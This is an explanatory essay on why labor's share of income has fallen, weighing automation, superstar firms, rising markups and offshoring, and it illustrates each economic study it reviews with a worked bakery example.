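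Growing firms may be more likely to buy robots, and large firms tend to automate first, so the robots may not have caused the growth in jobs at these firms. Alessandra Bonfiglioli and co-authors (2020) tried to correct for this in French data on robot importers by using the prevalence of replaceable tasks before adoption. They concluded that robots reduced employment and barely increased sales. The Danish and French figures also measure pay against revenue, not value added. If the bakery started buying ready-made dough, its pay would fall relative to its sales even if labor's share of its value added stayed the same.

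### An estimate for 19 countries

Robots are only one form of automation. In *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, Autor and Salomons (2018) tried to capture all forms using total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all measured inputs combined. They treated a rise in an industry's TFP across many countries at once as a sign of new technology, then traced the effects into other industries.

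Grossman and Oberfield report the results for 1970 to 2007. Technological progress reduced labor's share by 5.2% directly, within the industries where it occurred. Effects on those industries' suppliers and customers reduced it by another 2.6%, shifts of activity between industries by 1.7%, and changes in final demand by 0.7%. These are percentages of the share itself, so the total of about 10% is roughly 7 percentage points from an average starting level of 67% in the 19 countries.

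Autor and Salomons found that when an industry became more productive, it lost jobs, but its customers' industries and the growth of total demand created enough jobs to make up the loss. They found no comparable offset for the fall in labor's share. The effect on the share was absent in the 1970s and grew over time, mainly because wages responded less to productivity growth. This fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's account of a balance that shifted against labor.

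The estimate of 7 points probably overstates the effect of automation. TFP also rises when firms improve their management, products or use of materials, and Autor and Salomons acknowledge that they cannot separate these gains from automation. Comparisons between industries also leave out economy-wide wage changes, which could offset much of the effect. And the estimate does not explain why labor's share fell faster in the 2000s, when much of the US decline took place.

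### What a falling share means for wages

The cause of a fall in labor's share matters to workers. In Karabarbounis and Neiman's model, the average household's living standards rise substantially when cheaper capital causes the fall, but decline modestly when higher markups cause an equal fall.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, go further and argue that a lower labor share would raise wages in all 12 of the rich countries they studied. The hourly wage equals labor's share times output per hour:

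*w = λ × y*

If *λ* falls by 5%, from 60% to 57%, the wage rises only if output per hour increases by more than about 5.3%. Autor and Kausik ask which of a range of technologies, each with a different labor share, would pay workers best given the economy's capital per hour of work. Workers get little of what they produce if the share is too low, but output is lower if the share is too high because the available capital is poorly used. Under their assumptions, the share that maximizes the average wage depends only on capital per hour. When the actual share is above that share, more automation raises the average wage.

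One estimate for the United States is that a 1% fall in labor's share of income raises the average wage by 2.4%. In the same analysis, the falling share accounts for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

The condition itself is sound, since it follows from the definition of the wage, but the estimates have a serious weakness. Autor and Kausik put the US elasticity of substitution at 0.92. At a value of exactly 1, their equation for output per hour becomes

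*y = A × k^(1 − λ)*

where *k* is capital per hour and *A* is productivity, which they hold constant while *λ* changes. Suppose that there is $200 of capital for each hour of work and that labor's share is 60%. If *k* is in dollars, it equals 200, and a 1% fall in the share raises wages by about 2.2%. If *k* is in thousands of dollars, it equals 0.2, and the same fall in the share reduces wages by about 2%. The economy is the same in both cases. The answer changes because holding *A* constant describes a different change in technology when the unit of capital changes. The figures of 2.4% and 16% therefore depend on a choice of units, and they do not establish that a lower share would raise wages.

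The argument also assumes competitive markets. Autor and Kausik accept that if market power lowers the share, wages should fall, with no gain in output to offset the loss. They also take the amount of capital as given, although automation increases the need for it. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do any human task. While automation is slow, speeding it up makes wages grow faster, because it puts abundant capital to use. Beyond a certain speed, further acceleration slows wage growth, because capital becomes the bottleneck. If automation is faster still, wages stop growing and labor's share falls toward zero.

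Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, is more optimistic. In his model, better AI raises wages unless firms can substitute AI for workers much more easily than standard estimates of the elasticity of substitution imply. But those estimates mostly describe earlier machines, and AI may replace workers more easily than those machines did.

Evidence on how robots affect wages is mixed. Wages fell in the US commuting zones that were more exposed to robots. But Grossman and Oberfield review a study by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2018) that compared industries across countries and found that robots raised average wages while shifting employment away from low-skilled workers.

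## The case for superstar firms

Automation and cheaper capital lower labor's share by changing how firms produce. The share can also fall without any firm changing, if customers move to companies that pay workers a smaller share of value added. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* that this happened across most of the American private sector. They use "superstar firms" to mean highly productive companies with low labor shares that win a growing part of their industry's sales.

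### How the total can fall when no firm changes

Suppose the bakery's only competitor in town is a bread factory, and each has value added of $300,000. The bakery pays its workers 60% of that, or $180,000, and the factory pays 40%, or $120,000, so labor's share of the town's bread income is 50%. Some customers then switch to the factory, whose value added rises to $450,000 while the bakery's falls to $150,000. If neither firm's labor share changes, the factory now pays its workers $180,000 and the bakery pays $90,000, which lowers labor's share in the town to 45%.

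A firm's labor share is its output elasticity of labor divided by its markup, so if the factory has the same elasticity as the bakery, 0.667, its lower share implies a markup of 1.67, against the bakery's 1.11. Autor and colleagues expect such a gap because customers usually become less sensitive to price when prices are low. A very productive firm can therefore undercut its rivals and still keep part of its cost advantage as profit. Large firms also spread their overhead staff over more sales. In the US data, bigger firms had lower payrolls relative to sales in all six sectors that Autor and colleagues studied, though the relationship was not statistically significant in one.

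Sales might move toward such firms because customers can compare prices online, or because foreign trade enlarges the market. But tougher competition also forces each firm to cut its markup, which raises its labor share. If the factory's share rose from 40% to about 47%, the town's total would be back at 50%. In the model, the outcome depends on how unequal firms are in productivity. Under the Pareto distribution, which economists usually assume, the two effects cancel exactly, and labor's share falls only if productivity is more skewed than that. Since nobody can observe the distribution directly, the theory by itself does not predict a decline.

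### Within firms and between firms

To see what happened, Autor and colleagues used the Economic Census, a survey of US workplaces every five years, from 1982 to 2012. The six sectors account for about 80% of employment and GDP. They split labor's share of an industry or sector into two parts:

*S = S̄ + Σ (ωᵢ − ω̄)(Sᵢ − S̄)*

*S̄* is the simple average of the firms' labor shares, which counts every firm equally regardless of size. *Sᵢ* is the labor share at firm *i*, *ωᵢ* is that firm's portion of value added, and *ω̄* is the average portion. The second term is negative when large firms have low labor shares. In the town, the simple average stays at 50% when customers switch, while the second term falls from zero to −5 percentage points.

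In manufacturing, payroll's share of value added fell by 16.1 percentage points. The simple average among surviving firms fell by only 2.9 points, while the growing concentration of value added in survivors with low labor shares contributed 13.2. Closures of firms with high labor shares lowered the total by another 5.1 points, but new firms, which also tend to have high labor shares, raised it by 5.2.

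The census has no value added for individual firms outside manufacturing, so the comparison across sectors uses payroll as a percentage of sales.

| Change in payroll as % of sales, points (rounded) | Average surviving firm | Between surviving firms | Entry and exit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, 1982–2012 | −1.7 | −4.5 | −0.5 | −6.7 |
| Retail, 1982–2012 | +4.4 | −5.4 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
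| Wholesale, 1982–2012 | +4.7 | −4.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Services, 1982–2012 | +1.7 | −0.8 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Utilities and transport, 1992–2012 | +0.4 | −3.3 | +1.1 | −1.8 |
| Finance, 1992–2012 | +4.9 | −0.8 | −0.9 | +3.3 |

The between-firm part is negative in every sector, as the theory predicts. Outside manufacturing, however, the ratio rose at the average surviving firm, and in wholesale trade and services the total barely changed. The national accounts show a clearer decline in these sectors. Unlike the ratio, they measure value added, so the ratio may understate the decline.

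Sales also became more concentrated. The four largest firms' share of their industry's sales rose by an average of 1 percentage point every five years in manufacturing and 2.3 points in retail. Labor's share fell more in industries where sales concentration rose more. In manufacturing, a 10-point rise in concentration went with a fall of about 1.5 points in payroll's share of value added. Concentration measured by employment had no such relationship with labor's share, which makes sense if the leading firms can sell much more without hiring many more people.

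Autor and colleagues found that concentrating industries had faster growth in productivity and in patents per worker. This suggests that the leading firms won customers partly by being better, though growing concentration can also be a sign of weaker competition. The evidence is weak because, in manufacturing, the top four firms' gains in market share have a correlation of only about 0.09 with growth in patents per worker and 0.06 with growth in total factor productivity.

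Outside finance, rising concentration would predict about half of the decline in payroll relative to sales. In manufacturing, where labor's share fell most, it would predict only a tenth of the decline from 1982 to 2012 and about a third of the decline after 1997. Another calculation, based on markups, accounts for between a fifth and all of the fall in manufacturing. Autor and colleagues call all these estimates "highly speculative".

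### Plants whose share fell as they grew

The between-firm term can also become more negative even if no customers move to a firm that already had a low labor share. Suppose the bakery and the factory had both started with a labor share of 50%, each paying workers $150,000 out of $300,000 in value added. The bakery's sourdough becomes fashionable and it raises its prices. Its value added rises to $450,000 on the same payroll, so its labor share falls to 33%. The factory's value added drops to $150,000, but it cuts its payroll only to $120,000, so its labor share rises to 80%.

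The town's total labor share again falls from 50% to 45%. This time the simple average of the firms' labor shares rises to 57%, and the between-firm term is −12 points. An economist who saw only those last two numbers might conclude that a superstar had taken over the market, although neither firm was a superstar at the start.

Kehrig and Vincent (2020), in *The Micro-Level Anatomy of the Labor Share Decline*, found that American manufacturing looks much more like this second town. They used about 1.7 million observations of plants from 1967 to 2012. Labor's share of manufacturing value added fell from 61% to 41% over that period, but the median plant's labor share rose by more than 3 percentage points. In 1967, plants with labor shares between 50% and 80% produced most of the value added. By 2012, plants with labor shares below 32% produced half of it, yet employment had hardly shifted toward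 such plants.

Kehrig and Vincent then examined how this happened, using plants that operated throughout the period. Labor's share in this group fell by 22 points between 1982 and 2012, from 55% to 33%. If each plant had kept its 1982 portion of value added while its labor share changed as it did, the group's labor share would have fallen by only 4 points. If each plant had kept its 1982 labor share while its portion of value added changed, which is pure reallocation, the group's labor share would have risen by 5 points. The other 23 points of decline come from the two changes occurring together, as labor's share fell at plants that grew or rose at plants that shrank.

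The plants in this test produced only about a twelfth of manufacturing value added. But when Kehrig and Vincent repeated it with every plant, including those that opened or closed, they found that reallocation alone would have lowered labor's share by 1 point, compared with an actual fall of 19. Similarly, when Autor and colleagues used methods that give large firms more weight in the within-firm part, that part became more important, mainly because labor's share fell inside the largest firms. For manufacturing, then, the evidence is against the simple version of the superstar story, in which firms with low labor shares expand and nothing else changes. That version may still hold in other sectors, which Kehrig and Vincent did not test.

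Kehrig and Vincent looked at the fifth of plants with the lowest labor shares in each industry and year. These plants paid about the same wages as their competitors but produced about 2.8 times as much value added per worker. Over the previous five years, their labor shares had fallen by 18 percentage points relative to other plants, almost entirely because value added had grown. Employers' power to hold down wages is therefore unlikely to explain the low shares.

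Prices help distinguish gains in efficiency from gains in demand, because a plant that has become more efficient would be expected to charge less than its competitors, while one whose product has become more popular can charge more. Where the census recorded physical quantities, plants with low labor shares charged about 21% more for the same narrowly defined product, and their relative prices had risen by about 17% in five years. Kehrig and Vincent conclude that demand, such as the appeal of a brand, was central. But the price data cover only 4% of their product observations, mostly simple goods such as chemicals and metals, so this conclusion is less certain than the one about how plants grew.

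The low shares were also temporary. Of the plants in the lowest fifth, 58% had left it five years later, and the average plant regained about 15 of the 18 points. Kehrig and Vincent call these plants "shooting stars". Temporary drops can still lower labor's overall share permanently if they become deeper or involve larger plants, and Kehrig and Vincent found that the fall and rebound became more pronounced over time. Firms' positions, by contrast, became more stable. Autor and colleagues found that 82% of the 500 largest listed US companies in 2015 had also been in the top 500 five years earlier, up from 66% in 2000. A company can stay large for decades while labor's share at its plants rises and falls.

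### Large firms automate first

Hubmer and Restrepo (2023), in *Not a Typical Firm*, argue that automation should be expected to produce a rising labor share at the typical firm if automating a task has a fixed cost. The rise would otherwise seem to count against automation as well, because labor's share should have fallen everywhere if every firm had access to the same machines and used them.

Installing and programming a machine to shape loaves might cost $200,000 and save 10 cents a loaf. A factory that sells 5 million loaves a year recovers the money in about five months, but a bakery that sells 100,000 would need 20 years. The factory automates, and its labor share falls. It can also cut its prices and take customers from the bakery, so sales become more concentrated. The bakery still shapes loaves by hand. As wages rise across the economy, it has to pay its workers more, and its labor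 share rises because it cannot easily replace them with its existing equipment.

Large firms automate more. In a US survey of 300,000 firms covering 2016 to 2018, the largest 1% of firms in an industry were 1.7 times as likely to use automation technologies as firms somewhat above median size, and three times as likely to use robots. Hubmer and Restrepo, who use this survey, also estimated that 1% more capital raised output at the largest listed manufacturers by 0.11% in the 1960s and 1970s and by 0.31% after 2000. The effect changed less at smaller firms.

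They then asked what combination of cheaper capital (including machines for new tasks) and wider access to customers would reproduce the changes from 1982 to 2012. In manufacturing, cheaper capital accounts for most of the decline in labor's share and almost all of the rise in concentration. In retail, the shift of sales to high-markup firms accounts for 90% of the rise in concentration but only 20% of the decline in labor's share.

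These results strengthen the automation theory by showing that it can explain the firm-level pattern, but they are weaker evidence that automation caused it. Hubmer and Restrepo chose the size of the two forces to match the decline, and their calculation divides the decline between only those two. The stronger evidence is that the model reproduces facts they did not build into it, including the stable share at the typical firm and the temporary falls that Kehrig and Vincent found. But plants with low labor shares have higher prices, which is hard to reconcile with automation because automation lowers a plant's costs.

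Hubmer and Restrepo also disagree with Autor and colleagues about markups. In one estimate by Autor and colleagues, the average manufacturing markup, weighted by firm size, rose from about 1.2 to 1.8. Hubmer and Restrepo found no increase. Part of the reason is probably that the two teams made different assumptions about technology. An economist who assumes that large and small firms in an industry have the same output elasticity of labor must attribute a large firm's low labor share to a high markup. Hubmer and Restrepo let the elasticity vary with firm size, so they can attribute the low share to automation instead. The two teams also used different data, which may account for some of the gap.

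### Why the leading firms pulled ahead

Grossman and Oberfield complain that many studies of the labor share identify only proximate causes. The rise of superstar firms is one such cause, because it describes which firms gained but not what allowed them to gain. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is not a definitive causal test, and they leave several possibilities open.

One possible cause of rising concentration is information technology, which can favor large companies in much the same way as the loaf-shaping machine. Walmart invested heavily in systems to track its supplies and inventory, which a small retailer could hardly have afforded. Another possible cause is that competitors have become slower to copy the leaders. Autor and colleagues measured how quickly later patents cited earlier ones and found that concentration rose more in industries where citations had slowed.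 Leading firms may also have won their positions fairly and then used them to keep rivals out, a possibility the data don't exclude.

Some of the fall in labor's share may come from outsourcing. If a factory moves its cleaners to a contractor, their wages leave its payroll and its labor share falls, even though they still work there. Manufacturing industries that became more concentrated bought more materials from other firms, but the census does not directly record purchases of services such as cleaning.

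Most of these explanations have trouble accounting for slow productivity growth. If sales moved to the most productive firms, productivity in the whole economy should have grown faster, but its growth slowed from the mid-2000s. One possible explanation is that competitors became slower to copy the leading firms. Another is that a small productivity advantage was enough to win many customers but added little to total output.

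### Looking for AI's effect across firms

In the 2016–2018 survey, the largest firms were also more likely to use AI. Hubmer and Restrepo expect large language models to extend the range of tasks software can perform, so the same mechanism could apply. Renting an AI service costs much less up front than installing robots, which may let small firms adopt it sooner, but redesigning a company's work around AI can still be a large fixed cost.

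If AI's effect on labor's share is concentrated in large firms, an average over all adopters can miss it. Suppose 100 firms adopt AI, each with a labor share of 60%. Ninety-nine have value added of $1 million each, and the last has $99 million. If AI lowers the share to 50% at the large firm and changes nothing at the others, the average of the firms' shares falls by 0.1 percentage points, which a survey would probably not detect. But labor's share of the firms' combined value added falls by 5 points.

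Weighting firms by value added would reveal that fall, but the result would depend heavily on one company, whose labor share might have fallen for reasons other than AI. Weighting would also still miss some shifts between firms. If AI helped firms with low labor shares take customers from rivals that did not use it, the national share could fall without any change in the adopters' own shares. A firm may also adopt AI just as demand for its products is booming. Its labor share could then fall for a few years and recover, as happened at the plants Kehrig and Vincent studied, whether or not AI had any effect.

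## The case for market power

Sales can shift to companies with low labor shares because those companies are better at what they do. Too little competition can also cause that shift, or let companies raise prices. A firm with few rivals can charge a higher markup over cost, which leaves a smaller part of each dollar of sales for its workers. The best-known estimates of the rise in US markups come from two very different methods, and both give increases big enough to explain the whole decline in labor's share.

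### Profit as what is left over

If machines had replaced workers, the owners of machines should have gained what workers lost. Barkai (2020), in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, checked whether they did. To do this he had to separate the cost of capital from profit. That would be easy if firms leased all their buildings and equipment, because he could add up the rent. Since firms own most of their capital, he estimated what the rent would have been:

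*required return = cost of funds − expected rise in the asset's price + depreciation*

The cost of funds is an average of the interest rate on corporate debt and the return that shareholders require, which Barkai sets at 5 percentage points above the yield on 10-year government bonds. He also adjusts for corporate tax. Capital costs are the required return on capital multiplied by the value of the capital stock, which is how the bakery's $90,000 was calculated. Profit is what remains of value added after pay, capital costs and taxes on production.

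Barkai applied the method to US nonfinancial corporations from 1984 to 2014. The required return fell from 18.9% to 13.3%, mostly because interest rates fell. Firms did not add enough capital to offset the lower return, so the capital share fell 22%, from 32% of value added to 25%. Labor's share fell 11%. The profit share rose by 13.5 percentage points, which was worth $1.2 trillion in 2014, or about $14,600 per employee.

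These results fit the automation theory poorly. For every dollar that firms spent on labor, they spent 49 cents on capital in 1984 and 42 cents in 2014. Replacing workers with machines should have raised that amount.

If doubling all inputs doubles output, the markup equals 1/(1 − profit share). Grossman and Oberfield calculate that Barkai's estimates imply a rise in the average markup from 2% above cost to 19%. Those figures fit his 2016 draft, where the profit share rose from 2.2% to 15.7%, according to AcaWiki's *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*. In the published version it rose from −5.6% to 7.9%, so prices would have been about 5% below cost in 1984 and 9% above it in 2014. The ratio of price to cost rises by nearly the same proportion in both versions. But an average loss in 1984 suggests that the method may overstate the cost of capital at the start of the period.

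### Markups from company accounts

De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimated markups company by company, mainly for publicly traded US firms between 1955 and 2016. They used the same relation that connects the labor share to the markup, which holds for any input that a firm can adjust freely. Rearranged, it reads:

*markup = output elasticity of the input × sales / spending on the input*

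If 1% more of an input raises output a lot, but the firm spends little on that input relative to its sales, the firm must be selling its product for well above the cost of making one more unit. Company accounts show sales and spending but not the elasticity, which is the percentage by which output rises with 1% more of the input. De Loecker and colleagues therefore estimated it statistically for each sector and period from how companies' sales varied with their inputs.

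As the input, they chose the cost of goods sold, an accounting category that covers materials and some of the labor used in production. For the bakery, this might be $200,000 of flour and other supplies plus $140,000 for employees. With an elasticity of 0.72, the markup is 0.72 × 500/340, or 1.06. (The earlier figure of 1.11 compared value added, rather than sales, with cost.)

The average markup, weighted by sales, was fairly stable until 1980, then rose from 21% above cost to 61% in 2016. The median did not change. The increase came from firms that already had high markups and from a shift of sales toward them. This resembles the superstar pattern, but De Loecker and colleagues argue that market power caused both the growth of the large firms and the fall in labor's share.

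### Too much of an explanation

Suppose that technology stayed the same and only markups changed. Barkai's estimate that markups rose from 1.02 to 1.19 then implies that labor's share fell from 63% to about 54% (63 × 1.02/1.19), or 9 points. De Loecker and colleagues' estimate of a rise from 1.21 to 1.61 implies a fall to about 47% (63 × 1.21/1.61), or 16 points. The official share fell about 6 points, to an average of 57.2% between 2010 and early 2017, and part of that fall came from accounting choices.

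In Barkai's estimates, labor's share fell by 11% and capital's by 22%. A higher markup alone would have cut both by the same percentage, about 14%. Cheaper funds could explain the difference if the elasticity of substitution were below 1, because firms would then spend less on capital relative to labor as funds became cheaper. This would also have offset part of the markup's effect on labor's share.

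The 16 points are harder to defend. Some of the excess comes from how De Loecker and colleagues average across firms. Suppose two firms each have costs of $100, and one has sales of $100 and the other $300. Together they sell $400 of goods that cost $200, a markup of 2. Weighting their individual markups of 1 and 3 by sales gives 2.5, whereas weighting by cost gives the correct 2. Grossman and Oberfield report that Chris Edmond and co-authors (2018) recommend cost weights, and that the average markup then rises much less. In another respect the test understates the excess, because a given rise in the markup on sales takes a larger proportion out of value added.

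### Factorless income

Barkai's method has a different weakness. If the bakery's investors accepted a return of 5% a year instead of 10%, its capital costs would fall from $90,000 to $60,000 and its measured profit would double to $60,000, even if the baker changed no prices or wages.

Most of the increase in profit that Barkai finds comes from the fall in the required return. If the required return had stayed at 18.9%, the capital that firms owned in 2014 would have cost about 35.5% of value added instead of 25%, and the profit share would have risen by about 3 points instead of 13.5. The result could still be right, because in a competitive market cheap funds should lead firms to expand and undercut one another until the extra profit disappears, so profit that lasts for decades suggests weak competition. But this conclusion depends on an accurate estimate of the return investors required.

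Karabarbounis and Neiman (2019), whose work Grossman and Oberfield review, doubt that estimate. They use the term "factorless income" for the income that remains after subtracting pay and the estimated return on capital. It might be profit, a return on capital that statisticians fail to record, or an error in the estimated return. They find none of these explanations fully satisfactory but think the last is the most likely.

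Their main evidence comes from the years before Barkai's series begins. Real interest rates rose sharply in the late 1970s before their long decline. The same method therefore gives a profit share that was higher before that rise than in recent years, then collapsed and later recovered. Labor's share did not rise when profits supposedly collapsed. Matthew Rognlie (2019) adds that the usual explanations for markups, such as concentration, could not have produced such sharp reversals.

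Barkai calculated that if the extra return shareholders require for risk had grown by 3 points over the period, the profit share would still have risen by 10 points, and most research finds that this premium stayed flat or fell. He also considered unrecorded capital such as brands, staff training and organization, but it is an unlikely explanation. Existing estimates of its value explain only about 1 point of the 13.5-point rise. To explain even half of the rise, firms would have needed at least $22 trillion of unrecorded capital in 2014, over 50% more than all the buildings, equipment and intellectual property in the official figures. The method's implausible results for the years before 1980 remain a serious problem, because it may be unreliable for later years too.

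### Which costs, and which input

The estimates from company accounts depend on what counts as a variable cost. James Traina (2018) objected that De Loecker and colleagues left out spending on marketing and management. If the bakery cut production costs by $34,000 and spent the savings on advertising and an office manager, its cost of goods sold would fall to $306,000. With the same elasticity, its measured markup would rise from 1.06 to 1.18, although its prices, total costs and profit would be unchanged. Part of that markup would be the office manager's wages, which are labor income. When Traina included these expenses, according to Grossman and Oberfield, the upward trend in markups became much smaller.

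De Loecker and colleagues acknowledge that overhead grew from 15% to 21% of total cost, but they argue that markups grew more. They also calculate that profit after all costs, including overhead and capital, rose from about 1% of sales in 1980 to 8% in 2016, and that the firms with the most overhead earned the highest profits. These findings are a good answer to the claim that overhead explains the entire rise in markups. But the profit figures imply a much smaller change than the markup estimates do, since prices would have risen from about 1% above average total cost to 9% above it.

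Devesh Raval (2020) raised a more basic problem. A firm has only one markup, so calculating it from labor or from materials should give the same result. Raval found that the two estimates moved in opposite directions over time, and that firms with a high markup by one measure tended to have a low markup by the other.

Automation could produce such a conflict. In the earlier example, a loaf-shaping machine cut the bakery's labor cost from $180,000 to $160,000 and raised its capital cost by $20,000. An economist who assumed the technology had not changed would calculate a markup of about 1.20 from labor but would still get 1.06 from flour. The costs of hiring and firing could also make the two estimates differ.

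*Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes the markup in this method as a residual that absorbs everything the model or data fail to capture. In its review, economists who used the same data and statistical technique found either sharply rising markups or no such rise, depending on which input they treated as flexible and how much they let technology differ between firms.

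### The companies left out

Earlier critics mostly disputed the method. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, a comment with the same title as the original, kept the method but questioned the sample. They found that the code behind the 61% figure dropped 27% of the available observations, which the original article did not mention. Most of these came from companies that did not report overhead separately, which US accounting rules do not require. Ford, Delta Air Lines and UPS, for example, have not reported it consistently. Such companies tended to have lower markups, and the gap widened over time, so leaving them out made the average rise faster.

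With these companies restored, the average markup still reached a similar level in 2016, but almost all of the increase came from finance and insurance. The method works badly for those industries because the data count interest received as sales but usually exclude interest paid from the cost of goods sold. The measured markup of the mortgage company Fannie Mae rose from 267% in 2011 to 2,130% in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average markup rose only from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35. By the markup relation, that would lower a labor share of 63% by a little over 2 percentage points. When companies were weighted by cost, the average hardly changed.

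*市場支配力の増加とそれがマクロ経済において持つ意味*, a post on the Japanese economics blog himaginary (2025), describes the exchange that followed. De Loecker and colleagues replied that the new results came entirely from small drug companies with substantial costs and almost no sales, which distorted the estimated elasticity for their sector, and that their original finding holds with other choices of sample. Benkard and colleagues answered that removing the whole drug industry makes almost no difference to their results, and that removing only the companies with low sales gives just half of the original increase.

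Benkard and colleagues are more convincing, because a rise that occurred throughout the economy should not depend on how one treats a single industry. Their results also agree with those of Lucia Foster and co-authors (2024), who found a smaller rise in census data. In the full sample, sales still moved toward firms with high markups, and the highest markups still rose, though by about half as much as originally reported. But markups fell within the average firm, which is hard to reconcile with a general weakening of competition.

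### Concentration in which market?

Barkai also looked for market power in industry data, which avoids the problem of measuring capital. Across 750 industries from 1997 to 2012, he found that payroll fell more relative to sales in industries where the largest firms gained more market share. In his main calculation, rising concentration predicts the entire average decline within industries. In a version that uses percentage changes, it predicts 33% to 40% of the decline.

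The result is weakest in industries that face foreign competition, where labor lost most. Payroll there fell by 2.3 percentage points of sales, and concentration predicts only 0.2 points of that decline. Barkai points out that census data ignore imports and so measure competition badly in these industries. That may be why the relationship disappears, but concentration still doesn't explain the largest declines.

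A census industry may also differ from the market in which customers actually choose. Imagine ten equally large towns with one bakery each. A national chain opens a shop in every town and takes half the sales. The largest firm's share of national sales rises from 10% to 50%, but customers in each town can now choose between two bakeries. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and co-authors (2021) argue that this happened in many American industries, with concentration rising nationally and falling locally. Other research that Grossman and Oberfield cite finds a slight increase in local retail concentration. In manufacturing, national concentration was stable or falling once researchers counted imports.

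Lanier Benkard, Ali Yurukoglu and Anthony Lee Zhang defined a market as a set of products that consumers regard as substitutes. According to their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Concentration in product markets* (2021), concentration in these markets has fallen since 1994, both nationally and locally, but has risen in broader sectors. They attribute this pattern to efficient firms entering one another's markets. Even so, 42% of the industries in their sample were "highly concentrated" under the US merger guidelines.

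Falling concentration does not prove that markups fell. De Loecker and colleagues reject concentration as a measure for the whole economy because it depends on how markets are defined and may not track market power when products differ. But the same objection applies to Barkai's industry evidence, so concentration gives neither side much support.

Baker and Scott Morton argue that market power has grown because several methods with different weaknesses give the same result. That would be more persuasive if the weaknesses were independent, but a change in technology can distort the results of more than one method. In *Rising Market Power*, published in Network Law Review, Nathan Miller surveys detailed studies of individual industries and concludes that technological advances caused most of the long-run change in those industries, including some where market power may have grown.

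### How automation can look like a rising markup

De Loecker and colleagues let the output elasticity change over time and between sectors, but assume it is the same for all firms in a sector at a given time. Suppose a sector consists of one bread factory and 99 small bakeries. Every firm has a true markup of 1.25 and an elasticity of 0.80 for the cost of goods sold, so it spends 64% of its sales on that input.

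When the factory automates, its elasticity falls to 0.70 and its production costs fall to 56% of sales, but its true markup stays at 1.25. Because the sector contains so many bakeries, the estimated common elasticity remains close to 0.80. Dividing 0.80 by 0.56 gives the factory an apparent markup of 1.43, while the bakeries' apparent markup stays at 1.25. If the factory makes half of the sector's sales, the sales-weighted average markup appears to rise to 1.34.

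An economist would estimate that the median markup was unchanged, the highest markups had risen sharply and the average had increased, much as De Loecker and colleagues did, even though no firm had raised its markup. Grossman and Oberfield identify this as a built-in feature of the method. It could also explain why the implied fall in labor's share is so large.

In *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, a later review of the subject, De Loecker and Eeckhout reply to doubts about technology that output elasticities have not risen. This rules out a false increase caused by a rising estimated elasticity, which would push up every firm's markup, but not the factory's case, where the elasticity falls at one large firm and the estimate for the sector barely moves. Mert Demirer (2025) allowed technology to favor some inputs over others and, according to Fernald and colleagues, did not find a sharp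 rise in markups.

Barkai's method avoids this flaw because it requires no estimate of the elasticity. Automation could still distort its results if firms built AI systems or reorganized their work in ways that the official capital stock omits, because the return on that unrecorded capital would be counted as profit.

The factory's pattern could recur with AI if large firms use it to automate work before small ones do. The size of the false markup would depend on how firms paid for the AI. A company that replaced production staff with AI on its own servers would move spending from the cost of goods sold to capital, and its measured markup would rise. If it rented the AI and recorded the fee as a production cost, its cost of goods sold, and therefore its measured markup, might hardly change. A markup calculated from labor alone would rise in both cases.

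Comparing markups calculated from several inputs would help expose the error, as would price data. But automation can also create real market power. If the factory's machines cut its costs and no rival can match them, it may keep its prices where they were and earn a higher markup. Labor's share would then fall both because machines do more of the work and because the savings go to profit, so technology and market power would both be responsible.

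## The case for globalization and weaker worker bargaining

Even if technology and markups stay the same, labor's share can fall when work moves abroad or when workers lose the bargaining strength that won them part of their employers' profit. Both happened in the United States while the share was falling. Imports grew from 10% of GDP in 1993 to about 16% in 2010, and union members became rare in private companies. It is harder to show that either change caused the fall.

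### How offshoring lowers the share

Making dough relies more on labor and less on equipment than baking and selling bread do. Suppose dough-making accounts for $100,000 of the bakery's value added, including $80,000 in pay, and baking and selling account for the other $200,000, including $100,000 in pay. If the bakery imports frozen dough for $100,000 instead of making its own, its value added falls to $200,000 and its pay to $100,000. Its labor share drops from 60% to 50%, although no machine has replaced anyone and the remaining workers earn what they did before.

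If the dough-makers find equally labor-intensive work elsewhere, labor's national share may hardly change. Elsby and colleagues explain that offshoring leaves the remaining American production more capital-intensive, which lowers labor's share if the elasticity of substitution is above 1. But most estimates are below 1, and capital per worker did not grow faster in the 2000s, when the share fell most. Elsby and colleagues therefore suggest another explanation, that industries may be especially vulnerable to foreign competition when their labor share is high because they pay well relative to what their workers produce.

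Offshoring could also lower labor's share in the country that receives the work, because a task that is labor-intensive by American standards may be capital-intensive by Chinese ones. The international evidence is mixed. Reshef and Santoni compared countries and found that trade in intermediate inputs pushed labor shares down. Grossman and Oberfield cite an estimate that lower barriers to multinational production reduced the average country's share by 1.2 percentage points. But they describe a study of Indian manufacturers in which lower tariffs on capital goods and greater openness to foreign investment were associated with a higher labor share relative to capital's.

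### Import competition across industries

To measure import exposure, Elsby and colleagues calculated how much more value added each industry would have to produce if the United States made everything it imports. Across 59 industries, a 10-percentage-point larger rise in exposure between 1993 and 2010 went with an 8.7-point larger fall in the payroll share between 1987 and 2011. Exposure rose by a little under 4 points on average, which at that rate implies a decline of 3.3 points, out of the 3.9 that the national payroll share lost.

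Elsby and colleagues say this result cannot be interpreted as causal. Imports may grow because an American industry is already in trouble, and differences in import exposure explain only 22% of the variation between industries. Domestic outsourcing could also distort the comparison. Giannoni and Mertens (2019), in *Outsourcing, Markups and the Labor Share*, found that outsourcing lowered labor's share in many industries but hardly affected the national share, because the contractors' payrolls grew.

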